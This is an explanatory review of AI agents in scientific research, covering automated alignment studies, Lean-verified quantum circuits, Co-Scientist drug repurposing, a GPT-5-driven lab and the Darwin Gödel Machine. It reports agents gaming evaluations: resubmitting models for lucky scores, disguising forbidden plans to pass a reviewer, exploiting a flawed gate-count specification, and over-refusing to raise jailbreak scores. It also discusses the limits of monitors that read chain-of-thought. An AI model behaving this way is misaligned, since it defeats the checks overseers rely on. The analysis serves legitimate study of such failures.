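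Using several benchmarks was essential. When agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it worsened the result on a third. With a single jailbreak benchmark, methods could score well by also refusing harmless requests, and a separate check had to catch this.

The check for lost abilities was less strict. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following detailed instructions, and for five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The check was designed to reject statistically clear losses, but it used so few test questions that it would miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

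### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The study team implemented the ideas, and the people who proposed them never saw a result or had a chance to revise. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

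On three of the seven, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero. An idea scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark, so some of these ideas may have needed only a small correction that a single trial run would have revealed. The agents' result, by contrast, was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and Chen and colleagues note that this inflates it.

The size of the agents' lead also depends on which results are compared. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people 20%. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several searches, while the human figure averages six individual ideas. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should build the benchmarks, agents should search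 for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

### Do the forum and the starting directions matter?

The August study casts some doubt on the April finding about starting directions. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams without human ideas, seven in which all five agents started from the same human idea, and seven in which each agent started from a different one. Starting from different ideas made the search more varied at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead on average.

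The April result came from one team of nine agents with assigned directions and one without, so luck may have played a part. The two studies also differ in ways that could matter, since the August agents began with a literature survey and human proposals are much more specific than the vague hints in April.

The evidence that the forum helps is also thin. In a test on sycophancy, removing the forum reduced the share of the gap closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature survey reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition had only one run, and the two starting figures differ by about 6 percentage points, roughly as much as the forum seemed to contribute. A forum can also spread an exploit as easily as a good idea.

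### Cheating, and a test on a stronger model

After the runs, a monitor searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The researchers excluded all 39 attempts, only one of which had reached the top three on its leaderboard.

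The true number may be higher, since the monitor could miss cheating that left no trace in the records. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to mention in its reasoning that it plans to cheat. Anthropic warns that future models may not do this.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It could write training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its best dataset had about 2,400 examples. Petri was used both to guide the search and to measure the final result, so this experiment lacks the independent test that the small models had. It also covers only ten faults, while Anthropic's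 full training must address many more.

### Research problems without a trustworthy score

To compute PGR, the researchers need correct labels, both to train the strong ceiling and to grade the answers. PGR is meant to represent a situation where people supervise a system on questions they can't answer reliably. If that happens one day, they won't have those labels, and they will have to trust that a method that worked on small models still works.

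Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research is like this. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may disagree. They worry most about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model that nobody has deployed yet. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the rest, but in alignment research a dangerous model might already be in use by then.

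Combining many results doesn't solve the problem if they share a weakness. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to produce shared errors like this. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to design their own measures of alignment eventually, and a flaw in such a measure would affect all later research that optimizes for it.

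Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to evaluate fuzzy research. Researchers would still need a way to check those evaluators. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practicing on problems with known answers, such as finished research projects too recent to be in a model's training data.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each and $3,000 for model calls, and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in Anthropic's August study. They did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

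The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half their model budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written what they were reviewing. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

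## Quantum algorithms checked by formal proof

Many quantum programs can't be tested by running them because the machines they need don't exist yet, but a formal proof can replace the test run. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, describe how teams of Gemini 4 agents at Google searched for quantum programs that use fewer resources. A candidate counts only if it comes with a Lean proof of its correctness and resource use.

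A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, and changes it with operations called gates. A sequence of gates is a circuit. Ordinary computers can simulate small circuits, but the work generally grows exponentially with the number of qubits. The study's circuits for physics and chemistry use 333 to 6,033 qubits.

Here the Lean proof is part of the search loop, whereas in AlphaEvolve's work on Kakeya sets it came after the search. It gives the agents a pass or fail and a measure of the resources each circuit uses, so they can tell which of two correct circuits is better.

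### A specification with blanks

Researchers begin each search by writing a specification, a Lean file that defines the task and how to count the cost. They leave the circuit, its cost and the proofs blank for the agents to fill in, marking each with the placeholder "sorry".

The proofs use Hoare logic, a method for proving that if one condition holds before a program runs, another holds afterwards. For example, if a program adds 1 to *x* and the result must be at most 10, then *x* must be at most 9 before the program starts. For a longer program, the proof repeats this step for each instruction, from last to first. In the quantum version, a condition can hold to a degree between 0 and 1, and the proof shows that the final condition holds to at least the same degree as the initial one did.

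Agents can edit the files in their workspace, so they could weaken a theorem or add a convenient assumption. A separate verifier therefore compares every submission with a frozen copy of the specification. All theorems and definitions must match, no "sorry" may remain, and the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms.

### Independent teams and a meeting every four hours

Each researcher set up a team, either a single agent or a hierarchy of specialists. The prompts gave general instructions to reduce the resources required but no ideas for the particular problem. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), the researchers credit the results to their knowledge of quantum algorithms and the design of the teams. In this study, they put that knowledge into the specifications and didn't steer the searches.

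The teams share a wiki that holds the best solution to each problem, reusable pieces of proof, and notes on promising ideas and dead ends. A new solution enters only after the verifier rechecks it, and normally only if it lowers the cost by at least 5%. The notes go through review but need no proof, so they can be wrong.

Every four hours, agents from different teams meet on a forum to propose ideas and criticize one another's claims. A claim counts as a result only once a team proves it. The largest single saving in the photochemistry task, 34%, began as one team's proposal at a meeting, and another team refined and proved it. A note proving that a shortcut could not work was also useful, because it stopped two proposals from other teams.

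Shirobokov and colleagues traced each verified saving in the three scientific tasks to the source of its main idea. On average, 61% of the reduction came from ideas within a team, 24% from the meetings and 15% from other teams' wiki entries or Lean files. The share from other teams ranged from 13% for the fusion circuit to 63% for the enzyme. A single proof often combined several sources, so these shares are approximate. They report no comparison with teams that worked alone, which might have found some of the same ideas later.

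### Logical qubits times T gates

Physical qubits are error-prone, so future machines will combine many of them into one reliable logical qubit. On such machines, one kind of operation, the T gate, uses most of the resources needed to run a circuit. For four of the five tasks, the study measures these resources as the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates. This roughly represents the size of the machine multiplied by the running time. It also prevents a candidate from scoring well by saving a few T gates while adding an enormous number of qubits.

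| Task | Logical qubits | Cost before | Cost after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 5,650 → 4,338 | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Photochemistry | 6,198 → 6,033 | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Cytochrome P450 | 481 → 333 | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |
| Arcsine | 245 → 100 | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | 290 times |

The fifth task is a form of Grover search, a quantum method that finds a marked item in an unsorted list of *N* items in about √*N* queries. In this version, a program can make several queries at once, and several items may be marked. The measure is the expected number of rounds of queries, and other operations are not counted. The gain of 2.57 times is for finding every marked item and is the largest across 121 combinations of parallel queries and marked items. The largest gain for finding any one marked item was 1.22 times,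 and there was no gain when only one item was marked.

### Where the fusion circuit saves gates

The fusion circuit simulates how hydrogen fuel slows down an alpha particle. The fuel ignites only if such particles deposit enough energy in it. The simulated system contains one alpha particle, 218 electrons and 216 fixed protons.

Dividing each cost by the number of qubits gives the number of T gates per run:

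- before: 5.42 × 10¹⁵ / 5,650 ≈ 9.59 × 10¹¹
- after: 4.59 × 10¹⁴ / 4,338 ≈ 1.06 × 10¹¹

Each step of the simulation uses 42% more T gates, but the new circuit needs 12.8 times fewer steps, so the total number of T gates fell about ninefold. The saving in qubits accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3.

The number of steps depends on the combined strength of all the interactions the circuit allows for. The old circuit allowed for any number of electrons at the same point, but the Pauli exclusion principle, a law of quantum physics, permits at most two. When electrons are close to a proton or to one another, the new circuit uses the factor cos(π*n*/2), where *n* is the number of electrons at a point. For *n* = 0, 1 and 2 this equals 1, 0 and −1, the same as 1 − *n*, which gives the correct interaction apart from a constant. For *n* = 3 it equals 0 instead of −2, which would make the circuit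 wrong, but three electrons can never be at the same point. The factor never exceeds 1 in size, which keeps the number of steps down.

The specification made this possible by requiring correct results only for electron states that obey the principle. The Lean proof includes the argument that such states never put more than two electrons at one point.

### How strong the baselines were

Lean verifies the resource count of a new circuit, but people chose the baseline and calculated its resource count. The arcsine baseline comes from a 2018 paper, and its error is about eight times what the new specification allows. Shirobokov and colleagues note that a recent circuit for one part of the baseline could reduce the baseline's resource count by up to a factor of three. A threefold reduction would lower the gain from 290 times to about 97.

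Formal proof also contributed little to that gain. The agents first searched among arcsine circuits built from a restricted set of gates, which ordinary computers can simulate in seconds. Using testing alone, they cut the cost from about 108 million to 498,168, a factor of 217. After switching to Lean, they reached 415,200 with circuits that the simulator could still run. Only the last reduction, of 11%, used gates that the simulator can't handle.

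The chemistry baselines are more conservative. For cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down most medicines, the best published resource estimate was 2.26 × 10¹². The researchers roughly halved it by applying later improvements from the literature before making the comparison. Without that adjustment, they could have reported a gain of about five times. They also updated the photochemistry baseline, but the paper describes no similar update to the fusion baseline, a 2024 estimate.

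### What the proof does not cover

If the specification is right, the proof guarantees that the circuit works on every permitted input and stays within its stated cost. But the checker would not catch an error in the specification itself. Agents found a flaw in how one specification counted Toffoli gates, a common building block of quantum circuits, and lowered the count without improving the circuit. The researchers and teams had to revise the specification.

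The enzyme task shows how easily such a flaw can arise. The circuit has to estimate energies to within 0.001 hartree. If the task covered only the lowest energy, a circuit with no gates could pass by always returning a number close to the known answer, like the packing program that packs no items. The specification therefore requires one circuit to work for every energy level within 0.1 hartree of the lowest, and no constant can be within 0.001 hartree of both ends of that range.

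A specification can also be too strict. To match its baseline, the photochemistry task required correct results even for states that real particles can never occupy, which rules out the kind of optimization that let the fusion circuit use far fewer resources.

The photochemistry proof also leaves part of the circuit unspecified. It shows that suitable settings exist for about 3.3 million qubit rotations and puts an upper limit on the resources they require, but nobody has computed the settings. The same is true of the baseline.

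The measure used to compare circuits also has limits, since different circuits might be better on a machine that can perform many T gates at once. However, the three scientific circuits use fewer qubits and fewer T gates than their baselines, so they are better regardless of how the two are weighted. The fusion calculation still needs 500 runs of 106 billion T gates each, while the first error-corrected machines are forecast to perform around a million operations. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) announced the results on November 23 in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. The Lean library, specifications and solutions are public, so outsiders can repeat the checks and look for mistakes in the specifications.

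### Aletheia: a language model as the checker

Many problems don't have a formal specification, and writing one takes expertise. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent for mathematics, works in ordinary language instead. One component proposes a solution, another looks for errors and a third revises the solution. The cycle repeats until the checker accepts the result or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

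In December 2025 the developers gave Aletheia 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. Mathematicians could clearly judge 200 of its answers, and 137 of those (68.5%) were wrong. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that the other 63 were correct under some interpretation of the problem, but only 13 were correct under the intended one. Nine of those 13 problems already had a solution in the literature, so four results were new.

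If the checker accepted most of these answers, as the design suggests, it missed many errors. Lean would have rejected the faulty proofs if someone had stated the problems formally. It might not have caught the 50 correct answers to the wrong question, because an agent that misreads a problem can formalize its own misreading. In the quantum study, agents could not do this because people wrote the specifications and the agents could not change them.

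The error rate can't be used to compare the two kinds of checker directly, because many of the Erdős problems may have been too hard for any system at the time, whereas a complicated circuit can usually be optimized further. Aletheia also ran on a model from 2025.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest proof checked in Lean is that of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day.

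Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Alpöge's proof avoids the problem of González's stub by using an existing Mathlib definition written by other people. Comparator, the tool that protects the specifications in the quantum study, confirmed that the proof establishes that exact statement.

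The quantum results are in a weaker position than the Riemann statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The quantum specifications are new and much longer, and the team that reports the gains wrote them.

The remaining possibility was a flaw in Lean itself. Lean's kernel has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. Several of these independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

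Alpöge spent about six weeks on the problem with Claude, Anthropic's model, and guided the approach, so the work was not an autonomous search. He writes, however, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who considers the proof extremely likely to be correct but says no human understands it yet. Alpöge says he released the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

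## Hypotheses tested by laboratory experiment

A proof checker can establish that a quantum circuit meets its specification, but finding out whether a drug kills leukemia cells requires growing the cells and adding the drug. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

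Google's Co-Scientist uses language models to rank hypotheses, and scientists then choose a few to test. In a joint project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, robots tested tens of thousands of GPT-5's designs, and the results went back to the model.

### Co-Scientist's agents

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language and can add ideas or criticism as it works. A supervisor program divides the work among six kinds of agents, all built on Google's Gemini models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent's role.

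| Agent | Role |
|---|---|
| Generation | reads the literature and stages debates to produce hypotheses |
| Reflection | reviews hypotheses with the help of web search |
| Proximity | judges how closely hypotheses are related |
| Ranking | compares hypotheses in a tournament |
| Evolution | refines hypotheses |
| Meta-review | analyzes the overall results, which feed back to the other agents |

Later hypotheses build on text in the form of earlier hypotheses, reviews, and patterns in what wins and loses. When Gottweis and colleagues tested the parts separately, they found that web search was important for the Reflection agent because it kept the system from inventing ideas that seemed novel but were implausible.

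### The Elo tournament

In each match, the Ranking agent simulates a scientific debate about two hypotheses and picks a winner. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn the results into numbers. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*ᴬ and *R*ᴮ, the expected chance that A wins is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)/400)).

With a lead of 200 points, A's expected score *E* is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. After the match, A's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* scales the change. With *K* = 32, A would gain about 8 points for a win and lose about 24 for a loss.

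These formulas don't use experimental results, so one hypothesis would finish first even if all of them were false. A rating predicts how often the Ranking agent will prefer a hypothesis, and a language model may prefer one because it is well written or sounds like published work. Feedback from the tournament could also make later hypotheses better at winning debates without making them more likely to be true.

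Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose as the system spent more time on each goal. On 15 difficult goals, they also exceeded the ratings of human experts' best guesses, but all these ratings came from Co-Scientist's own tournament.

The evidence from human judges is weaker. For 11 of those goals, experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but four systems ranked at random would each average 2.5. It also had the highest average scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues say that studies this small can't support reliable conclusions.

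### Eight drugs tested on leukemia cells

The first laboratory test concerned acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs for new uses, and oncologists picked five from its top 30 suggestions for this cancer. Three of the five inhibited leukemia cells.

One of the three, binimetinib, worked at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar (nM). But it had already had limited success in a clinical trial with heavily pretreated leukemia patients, so a strong result in a dish is a poor guide to how well a drug will work in people. Co-Scientist first proposed binimetinib for previously untreated patients. In a later analysis, it recommended the drug for frail, heavily pretreated patients, who are much more like those in the trial.

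Next, the researchers asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table shows the concentration at which KIRA6 reached half its maximum effect, based on three independent experiments. TK6, a line of non-leukemic blood cells, served as the control.

| Cells | Concentration (nM) | Sensitivity compared with TK6 |
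|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | 10 | 18 times |
| NOMO-1 | 144 | 1.25 times |
| TK6 (control) | 180 | – |
| HL-60 | 870 | about one-fifth |
| MOLM-13 | 1,750 | about one-tenth |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold difference for KG-1a, but for two of the four leukemia lines, KIRA6 harmed the control cells at much lower doses than it harmed the cancer cells. The researchers also tested seven drug combinations on two cell lines. In MOLM-13 the drugs mostly strengthened one another's effects, while in KG-1a they did so in some combinations and interfered with one another in others.

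The paper describes no comparison with drugs chosen at random or by experts working alone, so the success rates of three in five and one in three are hard to interpret. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results justify only the claim that the system, with expert guidance, produced candidates that cell experiments supported.

### Liver organoids, with a human competitor

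In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested drugs for liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage, on organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue they grew from human stem cells. They added a drug and a protein that triggers scarring, then measured the glow of a fluorescent marker in the cells that produce collagen. The controls were untreated organoids, organoids that received only the scarring protein, and three drugs the team already knew to be effective.

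Co-Scientist suggested three types of drug that affect how cells switch genes on and off. Gary Peltz, one of the Stanford researchers, chose two other types after reading the literature. Two of Co-Scientist's types blocked fibrosis without harming the cells. The third was ineffective and toxic, and neither of Peltz's worked.

The measurements are fairly solid. The main comparisons used at least three separately grown batches, with more than 30 organoids per treatment. But the study compares Co-Scientist's choices with a scientist's on only five drug types, three of which Co-Scientist picked. If two of the five work, and who picked them makes no difference, there is a 30% chance that both will be among Co-Scientist's three.

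The most promising drug was vorinostat, an approved cancer treatment. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring (fibrosis). That figure measures changes in how cells package their DNA, not the reduction in scarring. The other successful type of drug also blocked fibrosis but reduced those changes by only 43%, so the measure is only a rough guide to fibrosis. The organoids also lack immune cells, which are important in many liver diseases.

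### How new were the ideas?

Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis. They then cite earlier experiments in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. *Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option*, a review of the class of drugs that includes vorinostat, describes a 2021 study in which vorinostat reduced the activity of collagen genes in human liver cells.

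In *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a New Scientist article reposted by Kowatek, Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics says that the drugs were all well established as antifibrotic and that "There is nothing new here." Google DeepMind counters that only a handful of papers had linked one of the drugs to liver fibrosis, and likens finding it to finding a needle in a haystack.

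The two sides disagree more about what counts as new than about the facts. The idea was already in the literature but had attracted little attention, and the organoid experiment added new evidence for it. Finding such neglected ideas is useful, but a smaller achievement than proposing a new hypothesis.

A third case, about bacteria, tested whether Co-Scientist could reach a conclusion that nobody had published. Some pieces of DNA carry antibiotic resistance genes between very different species, and it was unclear how they reach so many. After two days, Co-Scientist's top hypothesis was that these pieces of DNA use the tails of many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists at Imperial College London had already reached the same conclusion in unpublished experiments. The college's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* says they chose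 the question for that reason.

This was in effect a held-out test with one question. The researchers had done the supporting experiments before the system proposed the hypothesis, and the model could not have learned the answer from the literature. But they gave the system their own 2023 paper, which had reported that these elements take tails from phages in the same cell. José Penadés, who co-led the experiments, has said that all the pieces had already been published and that the system put them together.

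Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and has little access to negative results, so it may propose an idea that a laboratory has already tried without success.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

With Co-Scientist, people decide what to test. Gottweis and colleagues mention having the system learn from experimental results only as a possible improvement. OpenAI and Ginkgo built a loop in which a model used the results of earlier experiments to design each new round.

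The task was to make a green fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses a mixture of ingredients instead of living cells. The mixture contains DNA that encodes the protein, an extract of broken-open bacteria called lysate, and many salts, energy sources and chemical building blocks. These ingredients affect one another, so the best combination is hard to predict. The protein's glow shows how much of it the mixture has made.

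In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report six rounds of experiments over six months. Each plate had 384 small wells and tested up to 78 recipes in four wells each. The remaining wells held controls and known amounts of the protein. Robots filled the wells, usually left them for 20 hours and then measured the protein's glow.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
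|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 relied only on what it had learned in training |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | web access, a computer, a paper on the best published recipe, and better DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | results from round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | scoring of GPT-5's reasoning against criteria that experts wrote |

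The rows add up to 28,008 recipes, but Smith and colleagues report 29,527 for these 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates for the whole project.

A validation program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. Smith and colleagues found two flawed plates among the 480. On one, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, and every well contained only glucose and ribose.

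Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared the lysate, mixed the ingredients and loaded the machines. They also bought new ingredients GPT-5 suggested, although most of the enzymes on its list were not for sale. When measurements varied too much, people tested the solutions by hand and fixed them.

### What the 40% saving consists of

The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 per gram of the baseline, a recipe that another group published in 2025. Part of the saving comes from yield, which rose 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per liter. The rest comes from the mixture itself, which by these figures cost about $1,280 per liter instead of $1,676.

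Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the baseline's cost, and the new recipe uses less of both. But Smith and colleagues list these smaller amounts as standard for all their reactions unless otherwise noted, which suggests people chose them, not GPT-5. The ingredients that GPT-5 could vary account for only about $65 of the roughly $390 saved per liter.

GPT-5 therefore probably helped mainly by raising the yield, but it is hard to say by how much. The biggest improvement came in round 4, when the model gained its new tools and the published recipe just as the laboratory introduced better DNA and lysate. The baseline figures come from the other group's publication, not from a side-by-side test with Ginkgo's lysate. The team also did not give a conventional optimizer the same plates, although such methods have done well against language models at tuning code.

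There is some evidence that GPT-5 made useful suggestions of its own. Before it saw the published recipe, it proposed several of the cheaper ingredients the other group had used, including ribose and simpler forms of the building blocks of RNA.

### Noise, replicates and batches

Two wells with the same recipe do not produce the same amount of protein, whereas running the same program on the same input usually gives the same score. In the first round, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) exceeded 40% on some plates. After the staff changed several solutions, the median per plate was 17%.

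Noise matters most when a loop picks the best of many candidates. Suppose all 78 recipes on a plate produce 1 gram per liter, and individual wells vary by 40%. The average of four wells with the same recipe then varies by 20%. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the 78 averages will typically be about 1.48 grams per liter, so a recipe no better than the rest will seem 48% better. If individual wells vary by 17%, it will seem 21% better. Retesting the winner reveals the error, and Smith and colleagues retested their most promising recipes.

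Four wells on one plate can't correct an error that affects the whole plate. Lysate varies from batch to batch, and when the laboratory was busy, some plates sat for up to 30 hours instead of 20. From round 4, GPT-5 also received batch numbers and actual incubation times, which could help it tell a better recipe from a better batch. Guan and colleagues dealt with the same problem by growing several batches of organoids and comparing treated organoids with untreated ones from the same batch.

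### Small wells and larger tubes

The robots tested recipes in tiny wells, but the record of $422 comes from larger tubes, which were filled by hand and let in more oxygen. The table gives the average yield and standard deviation for three of the best recipes, based on four replicates in tubes and eight in wells.

| Recipe | Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes (g/L) | Yield in 384-well plates (g/L) |
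|---|---|---|---|
| Published baseline | $698 | 2.39 ± 0.28 | about 0.25 |
| Cheapest in tubes | $422 | 3.04 ± 0.30 | 0.29 ± 0.01 |
| Most consistent across containers | $430 | 3.04 ± 0.18 | 0.72 ± 0.38 |
| Highest yield in wells | $466 | 2.77 ± 0.19 | 0.78 ± 0.58 |

The recipe that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in wells among the report's six top recipes. A search based only on the robots' measurements could have discarded it. The large standard deviations make the nearly threefold gain in wells, from about 0.25 to 0.72, much less certain than the gain in tubes.

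The team tried another of the top recipes on twelve other proteins. Six reached a level visible in a standard laboratory test, and a second test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one cell-free system, and that the method may have biosecurity implications.

### Fewer tests, and no easy substitute

Over six months, the laboratory tested about 160 recipes a day, compared with about a million programs a day in FunSearch's largest experiments. The ingredients for one well cost about 3 cents at the published baseline's prices, not counting plastic, robots and staff. Generating and scoring one FunSearch program cost less than a tenth of a cent.

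The small number of rounds may matter less than it seems, because the best program in the EvoTrace runs was usually only a few steps from the starting one. However, those runs had many more iterations to find that short path.

One way to save experiments is to have a language model discard weak designs beforehand. In the first three rounds, a second model, acting as lead scientist, scored GPT-5's designs. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the scoring helped. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without any scoring. Co-Scientist's tournament rates a different kind of proposal, but researchers also need to test whether its highly rated hypotheses succeed more often in the laboratory.

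Analyzing the results is another possible source of error. FutureHouse's Robin proposes experiments for people to run and then interprets the data. It identified ripasudil as a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease, and ripasudil was the strongest of the compounds tried in a cell test. *Robin* (2025) reports that the system's data-analysis agent depends heavily on prompts from experts.

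Edison Scientific's Kosmos works from existing data and literature, so reviewers can check much of its work without a laboratory. In the evaluation reported in *Kosmos* (2025), reviewers repeated the system's data analyses with their own code, compared its statements about the literature with published papers, and marked each claim as supported, refuted or unsure. They judged its interpretations from the report alone. This kind of review can catch a faulty calculation, but a pattern correctly identified in one dataset may still fail to appear in a new experiment.

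## The Darwin Gödel Machine and the speed-up of AI research

A coding agent is a program wrapped around a language model. The program gives the model instructions and tools and acts on the model's replies. A discovery loop can improve this program much as it improves a packing rule, except that here the candidates also generate new candidates. An agent that becomes better at programming may also become better at writing its successor.

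The Darwin Gödel Machine, developed at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI, is a loop of this kind. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, since even a tool that seems obviously useful can worsen the performance of the model that uses it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks.

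### How an agent produces the next one

The archive begins with one simple agent. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never change, and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and rewriting whole files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few working offspring. The table uses a simplified version of this rule, in which an agent's selection weight is its score divided by one more than its number of offspring.

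| Agent | Score | Offspring | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9 | 5 | 14% |
| B | 30% | 2 | 10 | 29% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 20 | 57% |

The weakest agent is the most likely parent here because the system hasn't yet tried building on it. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being selected.

The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature. It then receives this proposal as a programming task to modify its own code. The modified copy is the new agent. It first attempts 10 tasks, and the system discards it if it can no longer edit code, because it could not produce new agents. On the SWE-bench benchmark, the remaining agents attempt another 50 tasks, and only the strongest go on to 140 more. Any agent that still works enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, whereas autoresearch would revert such a change.

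The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, because those rules are not part of the agents' code.

### From 20% to 50%

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix real problems in open-source Python projects. The team used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked for unsolvable tasks. Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. After 80 iterations, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and, in a separate run, from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

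A human programmer might have chosen the same improvements. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one.

The best agent scored 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks during the Polyglot search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. A score based on 50 tasks can easily be off by 7 points, and choosing the highest score favors agents that scored well by chance. The 50.0% on SWE-bench may also be somewhat inflated, because it comes from tasks that the search used to select agents.

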